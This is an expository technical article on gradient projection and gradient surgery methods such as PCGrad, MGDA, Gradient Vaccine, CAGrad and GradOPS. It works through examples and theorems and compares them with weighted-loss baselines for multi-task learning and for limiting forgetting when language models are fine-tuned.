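# Gradient projection and gradient surgery: from PCGrad to preventing forgetting in language models

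## What does it mean for two training objectives to conflict?

Gradient projection, or gradient surgery, is a family of methods for training a neural network to be good at more than one thing. For example, a language model may have to learn medicine without getting worse at arithmetic. Training changes the network in small steps, and a step that improves one ability can damage another. Projection methods work out which part of a step would do the damage and remove it before the step is taken. Researchers developed several of the best-known versions between 2017 and 2020 for image classifiers and simulated robots, and have since applied them to large language models.

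### Losses, gradients and the first-order rule

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each training objective has a loss, a number computed on example data that is higher when the network does worse. The usual loss for a language model is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word).

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient therefore points in a direction that increases the loss, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Each step subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient from the parameters, where the learning rate $\eta$ controls how far they move. Training repeats this many times, usually with a fresh batch of examples at each step.

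Now let two losses, $L_1$ and $L_2$, depend on the same parameters, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. A small step against $g_1$ lowers $L_1$. Its effect on $L_2$ follows from simple bookkeeping. The step moves parameter $j$ by $-\eta\, g_{1,j}$, and $L_2$ has slope $g_{2,j}$ in that parameter, so this one movement changes $L_2$ by about the product of the two. Adding up over all parameters gives

$$\Delta L_2 \approx -\eta \sum_j g_{1,j}\, g_{2,j} = -\eta\,(g_1 \cdot g_2).$$

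The sum of products, $g_1 \cdot g_2$, is the inner product of the two gradients. If it is positive, the step against $g_1$ lowers both losses, and if it is negative, the step raises $L_2$. In that case a step against $g_2$ also raises $L_1$ by the same amount, because the inner product is the same in either order. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) uses this sign to separate transfer from interference between any two training examples. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced PCGrad, calls two gradients conflicting when the sign is negative.

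Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradients of its two losses are $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, and the learning rate is 0.1. A step against $g_1$ changes the first parameter by −0.3 and leaves the second unchanged. Loss 1 has slope 3 in the first parameter and loss 2 has slope −1, so to first order the step lowers loss 1 by 0.9 and raises loss 2 by 0.3. The inner product of the gradients gives the same change in loss 2, since $g_1 \cdot g_2 = 3 \times (-1) + 0 \times 1 = -3$ and $-0.1 \times (-3) = 0.3$.

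Ordinary training on both losses would add the gradients and step against the sum, (2, 1). Loss 1 then falls by 0.6, but loss 2 rises by 0.1 because $g_1$ is about twice as long as $g_2$ and so dominates the direction of the sum. The total still drops by 0.5. Yu and colleagues do not regard conflict as harmful in itself, because a small enough step against the summed gradient lowers the summed loss.

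Papers often report conflict as a cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (same direction). For the example vectors it is about −0.71, an angle of 135 degrees. The cosine always has the same sign as the inner product, so either will detect a conflict. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) notes that the inner product tracks practical interference, while the cosine measures only direction. A long gradient at a slightly obtuse angle can interfere more than a short one pointing in the opposite direction.

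A single inner product or cosine also doesn't show how many individual parameters the two gradients push in opposite directions. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) splits the inner product into its per-parameter terms for Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight language model. One gradient came from general-knowledge questions the model already answered correctly, and the other from questions it was about to learn. The terms were positive on 49.6% of the parameters, but the negative terms were larger in magnitude, so the total was negative. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) reports a mean cosine of about 0.54 between gradients from different prompt templates, which is fair agreement, yet the templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the trainable parameters in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 64% in an 8-billion-parameter one.

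*Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested the rule, using steps of realistic size, on a real network that both answers questions about images and generates images. Zhang and Tang took a step against the image-generation gradient and measured the change in the question-answering loss. The measured change and the predicted change had a correlation of 0.84. The average cosine between the two tasks' gradients was only −0.13, a mild conflict, though it was negative most of the time after the early phase of training.

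Yang and colleagues measured forgetting on questions that a model already answered correctly. They kept the questions whose gradients conflicted with the new training data and ranked them by how negative the inner product was. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B had forgotten 36.0% of the general-knowledge questions in the most strongly conflicting third and 0.9% in the least conflicting third. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3.2 3B on medical exam questions, where the figures were 12.6% and 11.1%. The inner-product rule is strictly true only for vanishingly small steps, and real training takes many larger ones.

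### Removing the harmful component

Geometrically, any vector splits into a piece that lies along $g_2$ and a piece at right angles to it. To first order, only the piece along $g_2$ affects loss 2. Projection subtracts that piece and keeps the rest:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

where $\lVert g_2 \rVert^2$ is the squared length of $g_2$. In the example this is 2, so $g_1' = (3, 0) + 1.5 \times (-1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)$. Its inner product with $g_2$ is zero. A step against it leaves loss 2 where it was and lowers loss 1 by 0.45.

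The protection has therefore halved the progress on loss 1, which would otherwise have been 0.9. In general, a projected step keeps a share $1 - \cos^2$ of the original first-order progress. At the average cosine that Zhang and Tang measured, the share is above 98%, so removing a mild conflict loses little progress. When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projected step is zero.

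The result, (1.5, 1.5), also equals $g_1 + 1.5\,g_2$, because subtracting a negative multiple of $g_2$ means adding a positive one. For this step, projection is therefore the same as training on both losses with a weight of 1.5 on the second. Unlike in ordinary weighting, the weight comes from the current gradients and changes from step to step.

The idea also works with multiple protected directions. A method can store them, treat their span as a protected subspace, and remove the part of each update that lies in it.

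### Training together and training in turn

In joint training, data for every objective are available throughout, so each step can compute a gradient from each loss and alter either one when two conflict. In sequential training, the model learns one task and then another, and the data for the first are mostly or entirely gone by the time the second begins. Only the new task's gradient can be altered, and something else has to represent the old ability. Often this is a reference gradient, computed on a small sample of data. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) averages the gradient over 300 to 500 mathematics, factual and instruction-following examples to represent a language model's general abilities.

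The order of the data alone can cut a network's accuracy by more than half. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained a small network on 20 tasks, each made up of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The network reached 89% accuracy after five passes through the shuffled data from all the tasks. The same kind of network ended at 43% when it learned the tasks in sequence, again with five passes over each. They measured forgetting with backward transfer, which is the average change in accuracy on an earlier task between the moment the network finishes learning it and the end of all training. Backward transfer in the sequential run was −40 percentage points.

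This is catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Research on it goes back to McCloskey and Cohen's work in 1989. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) attributes it to changes in weights that mattered for the first task as they adjust to suit the second. It also happens in language models. In one experiment in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on medical exam questions cut a Qwen3 model's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems, by 32.5 points, to 44.1%.

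Zhang and colleagues write that forgetting occurs when the inner product of the new and general gradients falls below zero. Zhang and Tang reserve the term for substantial and persistent damage, so a negative inner product alone does not qualify. The second usage seems better because later steps can undo the damage from a single harmful step.

### How language models are fine-tuned

Most language-model experiments on projection fine-tune a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written demonstrations, and the loss falls as the model assigns more probability to each next token of the demonstration.

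Preference optimisation uses comparisons instead. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced its simplest widely known form, DPO. Each training example holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred answer. A frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, provides a baseline. Give each answer a score: the logarithm of its probability under the model in training, minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. With $s_w$ for the score of the preferred answer and $s_l$ for that of the dispreferred one, the loss is

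$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability, measured relative to the reference model, rises compared with the dispreferred answer's. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the reference. Projection methods can treat the gradient of the DPO loss like that of any other loss.

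Many experiments don't train all of a model's parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$, adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices to it, and trains only $B$ and $A$. Their shared inner dimension $r$, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 update to it has 65,536 trainable parameters. Researchers can then compute gradients, inner products and projections over the trainable parameters alone.

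The step usually comes from Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which is still among the most commonly used optimizers in deep learning, according to the *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025). For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Parameters whose gradients are usually small therefore take larger steps than their gradients alone would produce. Since the step no longer points exactly against the gradient, the first-order rule has to use the step Adam takes.

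### The ordinary remedies

There are several simpler ways than projection to handle conflict. In joint training, the obvious one is to minimise a weighted sum of losses, which gives each loss a fixed weight. In the example, equal weights let loss 2 rise, but a weight of 3 on loss 2 makes the summed gradient (0, 3). A step against that gradient lowers loss 2 by 0.3 and leaves loss 1 unchanged. Choosing the weights is difficult and usually takes several training runs.

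Replay mixes earlier or general data into the new training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) treats replay as an extra loss on the old data with weight $\lambda$, so replay is also a weighted sum of losses. When the original data are unavailable, samples from the language model itself can replace them.

A related method, the KL penalty, adds a term to the loss that measures how far the model's output probabilities on chosen text have moved from those of the original model, using the KL divergence between the two distributions. This trains the model to keep its original predictions, whether or not they match the text. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware. A KL penalty on text from another model's training set removed almost all the forgetting. Plain replay of the same text made forgetting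 worse than no replay at all, perhaps because it gave the model a second unfamiliar distribution to learn.

The simplest remedy is a smaller learning rate, which seems to help more than the first-order rule predicts. Under that rule, $\eta$ multiplies the gain and the damage equally, so ten steps at a tenth of the rate should end up in about the same place. Any advantage must come from what the rule leaves out. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to call software tools and compared two settings. The one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points worse on the new task and 9.27 points better on a suite of earlier abilities. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), however, simply lowering the rate reduced forgetting but left new-task accuracy uncompetitive. The smaller batches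 may explain part of the disagreement, since they allow more steps on the same data, and Marek and colleagues found that a lower rate needs proportionally more steps to reach the same loss.

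## How does PCGrad remove the conflict?

At every training step, PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", finds the pairs of gradients that conflict and projects only those. It can therefore respond as the angle between the gradients changes from step to step, whereas a fixed weight on each loss stays the same for the whole run. It also adds no weights to tune. Yu and colleagues designed PCGrad for training on several tasks jointly, but methods for training on tasks one after another had already used projection.

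### The algorithm

One PCGrad step goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of every task's loss with respect to the parameters that the tasks share.
2. Make a working copy $\tilde g_i$ of each gradient.
3. Take task $i$ and go through the other tasks in random order. For each other task $j$, compute $\tilde g_i \cdot g_j$. If it is negative, replace the working copy with

$$\tilde g_i - \frac{\tilde g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j.$$

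 If it is zero or positive, change nothing.

4. Repeat step 3 for every task $i$.
5. Add up the working copies and hand the sum to the optimizer in place of the ordinary summed gradient.

Step 3 compares each working copy with the other tasks' original gradients, not their working copies, so it makes no difference which task goes first in step 4. But the order in which a task's working copy is compared with the other gradients can matter.

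In the earlier example, $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, with an inner product of −3. Projecting the first gradient gave (1.5, 1.5). PCGrad also projects the second, which gives $(-1, 1) + \tfrac{3}{9}(3, 0) = (0, 1)$. The two projected gradients sum to (1.5, 2.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, a step in the opposite direction of this sum lowers loss 1 by 0.45 and loss 2 by 0.1, to first order. The ordinary step lowered loss 1 by 0.6 but raised loss 2 by 0.1.

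With two tasks, the combined update never conflicts with either task's original gradient. The projected $g_2$ is orthogonal to $g_1$, so it has no first-order effect on loss 1. The projected $g_1$ cannot raise loss 1 to first order, because its inner product with $g_1$ is $\lVert g_1 \rVert^2 (1 - \cos^2\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two original gradients, and this is never negative. Any first-order progress on task 1 therefore comes from its own projected gradient, and the same holds for task 2 by symmetry.

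This property applies to the vector that PCGrad outputs. Yu and colleagues usually passed that vector to Adam, which rescales each parameter separately, so the final step can still conflict with a task.

### Three tasks can still conflict

Now take three gradients: $g_1 = (1, 0)$, $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ and $g_3 = (0, -1)$. The first conflicts with the second and is at right angles to the third.

Suppose PCGrad compares $g_1$ with $g_2$ first. Projection turns $g_1$ into (0.5, 0.5), which now conflicts with $g_3$, so a second projection turns it into (0.5, 0). That vector conflicts with $g_2$ again, but PCGrad doesn't recheck earlier gradients. If PCGrad compares $g_1$ with $g_3$ first, it changes nothing because they don't conflict. Projecting against $g_2$ then gives (0.5, 0.5), which conflicts with $g_3$. One conflict remains in both cases, and which one depends on the random order.

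The combined update has the same problem. The projected $g_2$ is zero in both orders, while the projected $g_3$ is (−0.5, −0.5) or (0, −0.5). Of the four possible sums, one is zero and the other three raise loss 2.

This is a hard case because the three gradients add up to zero. The inner products of any step with the three gradients therefore also add up to zero, so a step that helps one task must hurt another. Ordinary training would stop here, while PCGrad usually keeps updating the parameters. But the defect also appears when there is a step that would hurt no task. If each gradient has an extra slope of 0.1 in a third parameter, a step in that parameter alone lowers all three losses, yet for some projection orders PCGrad's combined update still raises loss 2.

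Yu and colleagues shuffle the order of the projections so that PCGrad treats the tasks alike on average. On a set of 50 simulated robot tasks, random order did much better than a fixed one. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) take this as a sign that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be right. If removing conflict were all that mattered, a fixed order should work about as well.

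### Conflict, unequal gradients and curvature

Yu and colleagues propose that joint training goes badly when three conditions, which they call the "tragic triad", occur together: the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss has high positive curvature. Conflict alone can't explain the harm, since small steps can still lower the summed loss.

The first-order rule ignores curvature, the rate at which the slope changes along a step. When curvature is positive, a loss falls by less than the rule predicts or rises by more. If one task's gradient is much longer than the other's, it sets the direction of their sum. That task's loss then falls by less than predicted while the other task's loss rises by more, so the total loss can go up.

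In the running example, the ordinary step is 0.1 times (2, 1), and the first-order rule predicts that it lowers the summed loss by 0.5. The second-order correction is half the curvature along the step times the step's squared length, and the squared length is 0.05. If the curvature is 20, the correction is 0.5, which cancels the predicted fall.

A smaller learning rate would also fix this, with or without conflict, so the case for PCGrad has to be that a smaller rate is too slow. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter problem in which each loss forms a deep, curved valley. Adam stalled at a point on the valley floor where all three conditions held. Liu and colleagues started from five points in a modified version of the problem. Ordinary training with Adam got stuck from two of them, jumping between the steep walls without moving along the floor. PCGrad did not get stuck from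 any of the five.

There is less evidence from a real network. Yu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on two tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button, and measured the conditions over the first 100 iterations. Curvature was positive and rising. Most steps with conflicting gradients also met the paper's condition on unequal lengths until the PCGrad run began to learn the second task, after which the share fell. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it comes from one pair of tasks and could also be a by-product of learning, because a task on which the robot has not yet earned any reward may have a small gradient.

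### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's two main theorems both cover the case of two tasks. In what follows, $F = L_1 + L_2$ is the summed loss, $g = g_1 + g_2$ is its gradient, and $M$ is the gradient's Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change. In effect, $M$ caps the curvature of $F$ in every direction.

Theorem 1 is about where PCGrad ends up. It assumes that both losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate local minima, and that the learning rate $\eta$ is at most $1/M$. PCGrad then converges either to the minimum of $F$ or to a point where $\cos\phi = -1$. The proof shows that each step with conflicting gradients lowers $F$ by at least

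$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,(1 - \cos^2\phi)\,\lVert g \rVert^2.$$

This amount is positive unless $g$ is zero or the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the second case, both projected gradients are zero and PCGrad stops, even if the summed loss could still fall. For example, if $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 0)$, the summed gradient is $(2, 0)$, and ordinary training would keep moving in the opposite direction, $(-2, 0)$.

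Such a stopping point is Pareto stationary, which means that some weighted average of the gradients is zero and no small step lowers every loss at once. It need not be a good compromise. Yu and colleagues argue that gradients from random batches are noisy and will almost never be exactly opposite. That is fair, but progress can still be slow when the gradients are nearly opposite. At a cosine of −0.99, the factor $1 - \cos^2\phi$ is only 0.02. They report no such slowdown in their training curves.

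An appendix extends the result to more tasks by assuming that the PCGrad update stays within 60 degrees of the ordinary gradient, but the algorithm does not enforce this.

Theorem 2 drops convexity and compares a single PCGrad step with a single ordinary step of the same learning rate. Let $m$ be a lower limit on the curvature of $F$ along the ordinary step, so $m \le M$. Two further quantities describe the gradients:

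$$\Phi = \frac{2\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + \lVert g_2\rVert^2}, \qquad \xi = (1-\cos^2\phi)\,\frac{\lVert g_1 - g_2\rVert^2}{\lVert g_1 + g_2\rVert^2}.$$

$\Phi$ is 1 when the gradients have equal length and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge. $\xi$ looks obscure, but for conflicting gradients it works out to be the squared length of the PCGrad update divided by the squared length of the ordinary one. PCGrad reaches a summed loss at least as low as the ordinary step does if three conditions hold:

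- $\cos\phi \le -\Phi$: the conflict is strong enough, given how unequal the gradients are.
- $m \ge \xi M$: the curvature along the ordinary step is high enough.
- $\eta \ge 2/(m - \xi M)$: the learning rate is large enough.

The running example fails the first condition because its cosine, −0.71, is not below $-\Phi$, which is −0.77. It also fails the second, because $\xi$ is 1.7 and $m$ can't exceed $M$. The gradients (10, 0) and (−1, 0.5), whose lengths differ more, can meet both conditions. Their cosine is −0.89, $\Phi$ is 0.22 and $\xi$ is 0.30. Even at the highest possible curvature, $m = M$, the learning rate must be at least $2.85/M$.

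This rate is nearly three times the maximum that Theorem 1 allows. In general, the third condition requires a learning rate of at least $2/M$, so no rate satisfies both theorems. The condition also requires at least $2/m$, and at that rate the ordinary step no longer lowers $F$, as the example with a curvature of 20 showed. Theorem 2 therefore compares PCGrad with ordinary training whose steps are already too long, and it doesn't guarantee that PCGrad's own step lowers the loss. In their robot experiment, Yu and colleagues checked that the curvature was positive, that the first condition usually held, and that $\xi$ was usually below 1. They did not report whether the learning rate was large enough to meet the third condition.

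A third theorem, in the appendix, adds the case of mild conflict and small steps, which includes the running example. To first order, PCGrad lowers the summed loss by 0.55 in that example, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary step. But PCGrad's update is 30% longer. An ordinary step of the same length would lower the summed loss by 0.65, because no other direction reduces it faster per unit of distance.

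### The experiments of 2020

The theory leaves many questions open, so the evidence for PCGrad is mainly experimental. The supervised experiments used five standard image datasets. For CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues treated each of 20 broad groups of object classes as a task. CelebA has 200,000 face images labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and predicting each attribute is a task. NYUv2 has indoor scenes, and the tasks are to label the objects, estimate depth and predict which way each surface faces. CityScapes has street scenes, and the tasks are labelling and depth estimation. Each MultiMNIST image contains two handwritten digits, and reading each digit is a task.

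Yu and colleagues compared PCGrad with the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) on CelebA and MultiMNIST. Sener and Koltun (2018) had adapted MGDA to deep networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*. On NYUv2 and CityScapes, Yu and colleagues added PCGrad to MTAN, a shared network in which each task has its own attention modules.

| Data | Measure | Compared with | Result without PCGrad | Result with PCGrad |
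|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (higher is better) | A separate network for each task | 67.7% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (higher is better) | The same routing network, which learns which modules each task uses | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| CelebA | Error (lower is better) | MGDA | 8.95% | 8.69% |
| NYUv2, object labels | Overlap with the true regions (higher is better) | MTAN with the same method of weighting the losses | 17.67 | 20.17 |
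| NYUv2, depth | Absolute error (lower is better) | MTAN with the same method of weighting the losses | 0.5927 | 0.5904 |

MTAN with PCGrad had the best score on eight of the nine NYUv2 measures. On CityScapes, PCGrad improved three of MTAN's four scores but made the absolute depth error worse. On MultiMNIST, it beat MGDA by 0.13 percentage points on one digit and 0.55 on the other. The gains on MultiMNIST, on CelebA and in NYUv2's absolute depth error are small, and the tables give no error ranges. The competing methods' NYUv2 scores came from an earlier paper.

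The training curves on NYUv2 do not fit the paper's explanation very well. If PCGrad helped by getting the optimizer out of steep valleys, the training loss should have fallen faster. It fell at about the same rate with and without PCGrad, but the loss on unseen images ended lower with PCGrad for two of the three tasks. Yu and colleagues conclude that in supervised learning PCGrad acts more like regularisation, helping the network generalise, and suggest that it makes the tasks share more of what they learn.

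The gains were much larger in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. Meta-World is a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object, and includes a set of 10 tasks (MT10) and a set of 50 (MT50). When PCGrad was combined with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, a single shared network learned all the tasks in MT10 and about 70% of those in MT50, compared with fewer than half in each set without PCGrad. Separate networks for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50.

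Liu and colleagues later reran these benchmarks for 2 million steps, compared with 5 million and 20 million in the original runs. PCGrad's success rate was 72% on MT10 and 50% on MT50. An ordinary shared network reached 49% and 36%, and a separate network for each task reached 90% and 74%. PCGrad still outperformed ordinary joint training, but with less training it no longer matched separate networks.

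PCGrad changes both the direction and the length of the update, so either could explain the gains. Yu and colleagues tested each change alone on the robot tasks. One variant used PCGrad's direction with the ordinary length, and the other used PCGrad's length with the ordinary direction. Both did worse than full PCGrad, and the variant that changed only the length did much worse. It performed about as well as GradNorm, an earlier method that only rescales the tasks' gradients. The change in direction therefore seems to account for most of the benefit.

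Yu and colleagues also compared PCGrad with CosReg, which adds a penalty that pushes the cosine between any two tasks' gradients towards zero, whether it is positive or negative. PCGrad performed much better on MT10. They take this to mean that agreement between tasks is worth keeping, which is why PCGrad leaves two gradients unchanged when their inner product is positive.

### Four related methods

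**MGDA** is older than PCGrad and avoids its trouble with three or more tasks. Jean-Antoine Désidéri published it in 2012. It considers every weighted average of the tasks' gradients, with weights that are non-negative and add up to one, and picks the shortest. For two tasks the weight on $g_1$ has a closed form,

$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 - g_2 \rVert^2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. In the running example $\alpha$ is 5/17 and the update is about (0.18, 0.71), which lowers both losses by the same 0.05. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) gives an equivalent definition: the chosen step makes the slowest-improving loss improve as fast as possible, with a penalty on the length of the step. For any number of tasks, the result is either a direction that lowers every loss or zero, and zero means that the point is Pareto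 stationary. The price is that a shortest vector leans towards whichever task has the smallest gradient. When Liu and colleagues used MGDA to train an image classifier with two auxiliary tasks and 500 labelled images, accuracy fell from 67% to 49%, because MGDA largely neglected the main task.

**Gradient Vaccine** deals with the cases in which PCGrad does nothing. Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Vaccine*, trained translation models on 25 languages paired with English and found that related languages had more similar gradients. Many pairs had positive cosines throughout, so PCGrad was rarely active. Wang and colleagues point out that PCGrad in effect gives every pair of tasks the same target, a cosine of zero. For French and Spanish, a cosine slightly above zero may already be a sign of trouble. Their method keeps a running average of the cosine for each pair and uses it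 as the target. When the current cosine $c$ is below the target $c^*$, it adds to $g_i$ the following multiple of $g_j$, which brings the cosine up to the target:

$$\frac{\lVert g_i\rVert\left(c^*\sqrt{1-c^2} - c\sqrt{1-c^{*2}}\right)}{\lVert g_j\rVert\sqrt{1-c^{*2}}}.$$

Setting $c^* = 0$ gives PCGrad's projection. In a smaller four-language test of translation out of English, ordinary joint training averaged 22.5 on BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations. PCGrad averaged 22.7 and Gradient Vaccine 23.3. Applying PCGrad separately to each layer raised its average to 22.9, so this simpler change can account for part of a gain like Gradient Vaccine's.

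**CAGrad**, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced, addresses the question of where training ends. PCGrad and MGDA can both stop at any Pareto-stationary point, and which one they reach depends on where they start. CAGrad takes the average gradient $g_0$ and searches a ball around it for the update $d$ that most helps the worst-off task:

$$\max_d \min_i\; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert d - g_0\rVert \le c\,\lVert g_0\rVert.$$

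The user chooses $c$. At $c = 0$ the method is ordinary gradient descent, and as $c$ grows it approaches MGDA. If $c$ is below 1, the update always points partly along $g_0$, so with a suitable learning rate the average loss keeps falling until its gradient vanishes. However, some conflict may remain. In the running example, loss 2 still rises for any $c$ below about 0.32, while at $c = 0.5$ both losses fall. On MT10, CAGrad succeeded 83% of the time and PCGrad 72%. On MT50 the rates were 52% and 50%, a difference about as large as the measurement uncertainty.

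**GradOPS** removes the conflict that PCGrad leaves behind with three or more tasks. When a task's gradient conflicts with any other, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning*, remove its component in the whole subspace that the other gradients span. The remaining gradient is at right angles to every other task's gradient, so the order of the tasks no longer matters and the sum can't conflict with any of them. This removes more than PCGrad does, including whatever the gradient shared with tasks that agreed with it. In the three-vector example, the other two gradients always span the whole plane, so every gradient is reduced to zero. GradOPS then falls back on MGDA, which correctly stops.

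GradOPS also reweights the projected gradients using a parameter $\alpha$. A negative $\alpha$ shifts the update towards the tasks making the least progress, and a positive $\alpha$ shifts it towards those making the most. To first order, no such reweighting increases any task's loss, because none of the projected gradients conflicts with any task's gradient.

Most of the measured benefit seems to come from the reweighting. On NYUv2, Zhu and colleagues compared each method with separate networks. PCGrad scored 5.7% worse on average, and GradOPS without reweighting scored 4.3% worse. With reweighting ($\alpha = -1$), GradOPS scored 0.2% better. They also added a similar reweighting to PCGrad on a task of predicting income, marital status and education from census records. Fully removing the conflict helped there, but less than the choice of weights did. Reweighting raised PCGrad's average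 score from 0.9365 to 0.9384, where 1 is perfect, and the best GradOPS run reached 0.9396.

PCGrad treats all tasks as equally important. Bohn, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning*, modified it to give some tasks priority. Their method draws a task at random, favouring tasks with a larger share of the total loss. It leaves that task's gradient intact and projects the gradients that conflict with it. When the gradients agree, the priorities have no effect. On a driving benchmark, this improved object detection by up to 4.6% over PCGrad, and the labelling of road layout by up to 3.2%.

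## Does PCGrad beat a well-tuned weighted sum of the losses?

In supervised learning, PCGrad mostly does not beat a well-tuned weighted sum of the losses. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 put more work into ordinary joint training than earlier papers had, and PCGrad's advantage largely disappeared. This is less surprising given that every PCGrad step is algebraically a step on some weighted sum of the losses.

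### PCGrad as a changing set of weights

With two conflicting tasks, adding the two projected gradients and collecting terms gives

$$\left(1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\right) g_1 + \left(1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\right) g_2.$$

The inner product is negative, so both weights are above 1, and the task with the shorter gradient gets the larger weight. In the running example, with $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, the weights are 4/3 and 5/2. The weighted sum is $(4, 0) + (-2.5, 2.5) = (1.5, 2.5)$, which is PCGrad's update.

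Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved the general case. Let $d_{ji}$ be the multiple of $g_i$ that PCGrad adds while it projects task $j$'s gradient. Over the whole step, task $i$ then has the weight

$$1 + \sum_{j \ne i} d_{ji}, \qquad 0 \le d_{ji} \le \frac{\lVert g_j\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}.$$

The upper limit holds because projection never lengthens a vector, so the working copy of $g_j$ is never longer than $g_j$. With three or more tasks, the weights also depend on the random order of the projections. Kurin and colleagues therefore compare PCGrad to random loss weighting, which draws new random weights at every step.

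The weights change the size of the step as well as its direction. In the example, PCGrad's update is 30% longer than the plain sum, (2, 1). A weighted sum would take the same step with weights of about 0.70 and 1.30, which add up to 2 like the plain sum's, and a learning rate of 0.19 instead of 0.1. If the two gradients have equal length, both weights equal $1 - \cos\phi$, and PCGrad's update has the same direction as the plain sum. At a cosine of −0.5, this is the same as using the plain sum with a learning rate 1.5 times as large.

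A comparison at a single learning rate therefore mixes the effects of direction and step size. Adam cancels a constant rescaling of the gradient, but not one that changes from step to step. Yu and colleagues separated the two effects on their robot tasks and found that direction mattered more.

PCGrad could still beat a fixed weighting of the losses. Its weights change at every step, so it could reach a solution that no fixed weights would reach. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens on real networks.

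### Three attempts at a stronger baseline

Kurin and colleagues gave every task the same weight and instead tuned the regularisation, the techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. On the CelebA face images, they added dropout, which switches off random units during training, and chose the strength of a penalty on large parameters separately for each method. They selected models on validation images and reported results on separate test images, as is standard. They say that several papers in this field, including the one that introduced PCGrad, had reported validation results instead.

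PCGrad and the plain sum were within 0.03 percentage points of each other on CelebA and on MultiMNIST, where each image contains two digits. On the CityScapes street scenes, PCGrad's average was slightly better on all four measures, but most of the differences were smaller than the uncertainty. On CelebA, PCGrad used the plain sum's learning rate, as in the original PCGrad experiments, so the step-size problem remains in that comparison.

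They then removed the regularisation on CelebA. The plain sum began to overfit earlier than PCGrad, and a penalty on large parameters delayed overfitting much as PCGrad did. Even without the penalty, stopping the plain sum at its best epoch gave comparable accuracy. This supports Yu and colleagues' reading of their own supervised results.

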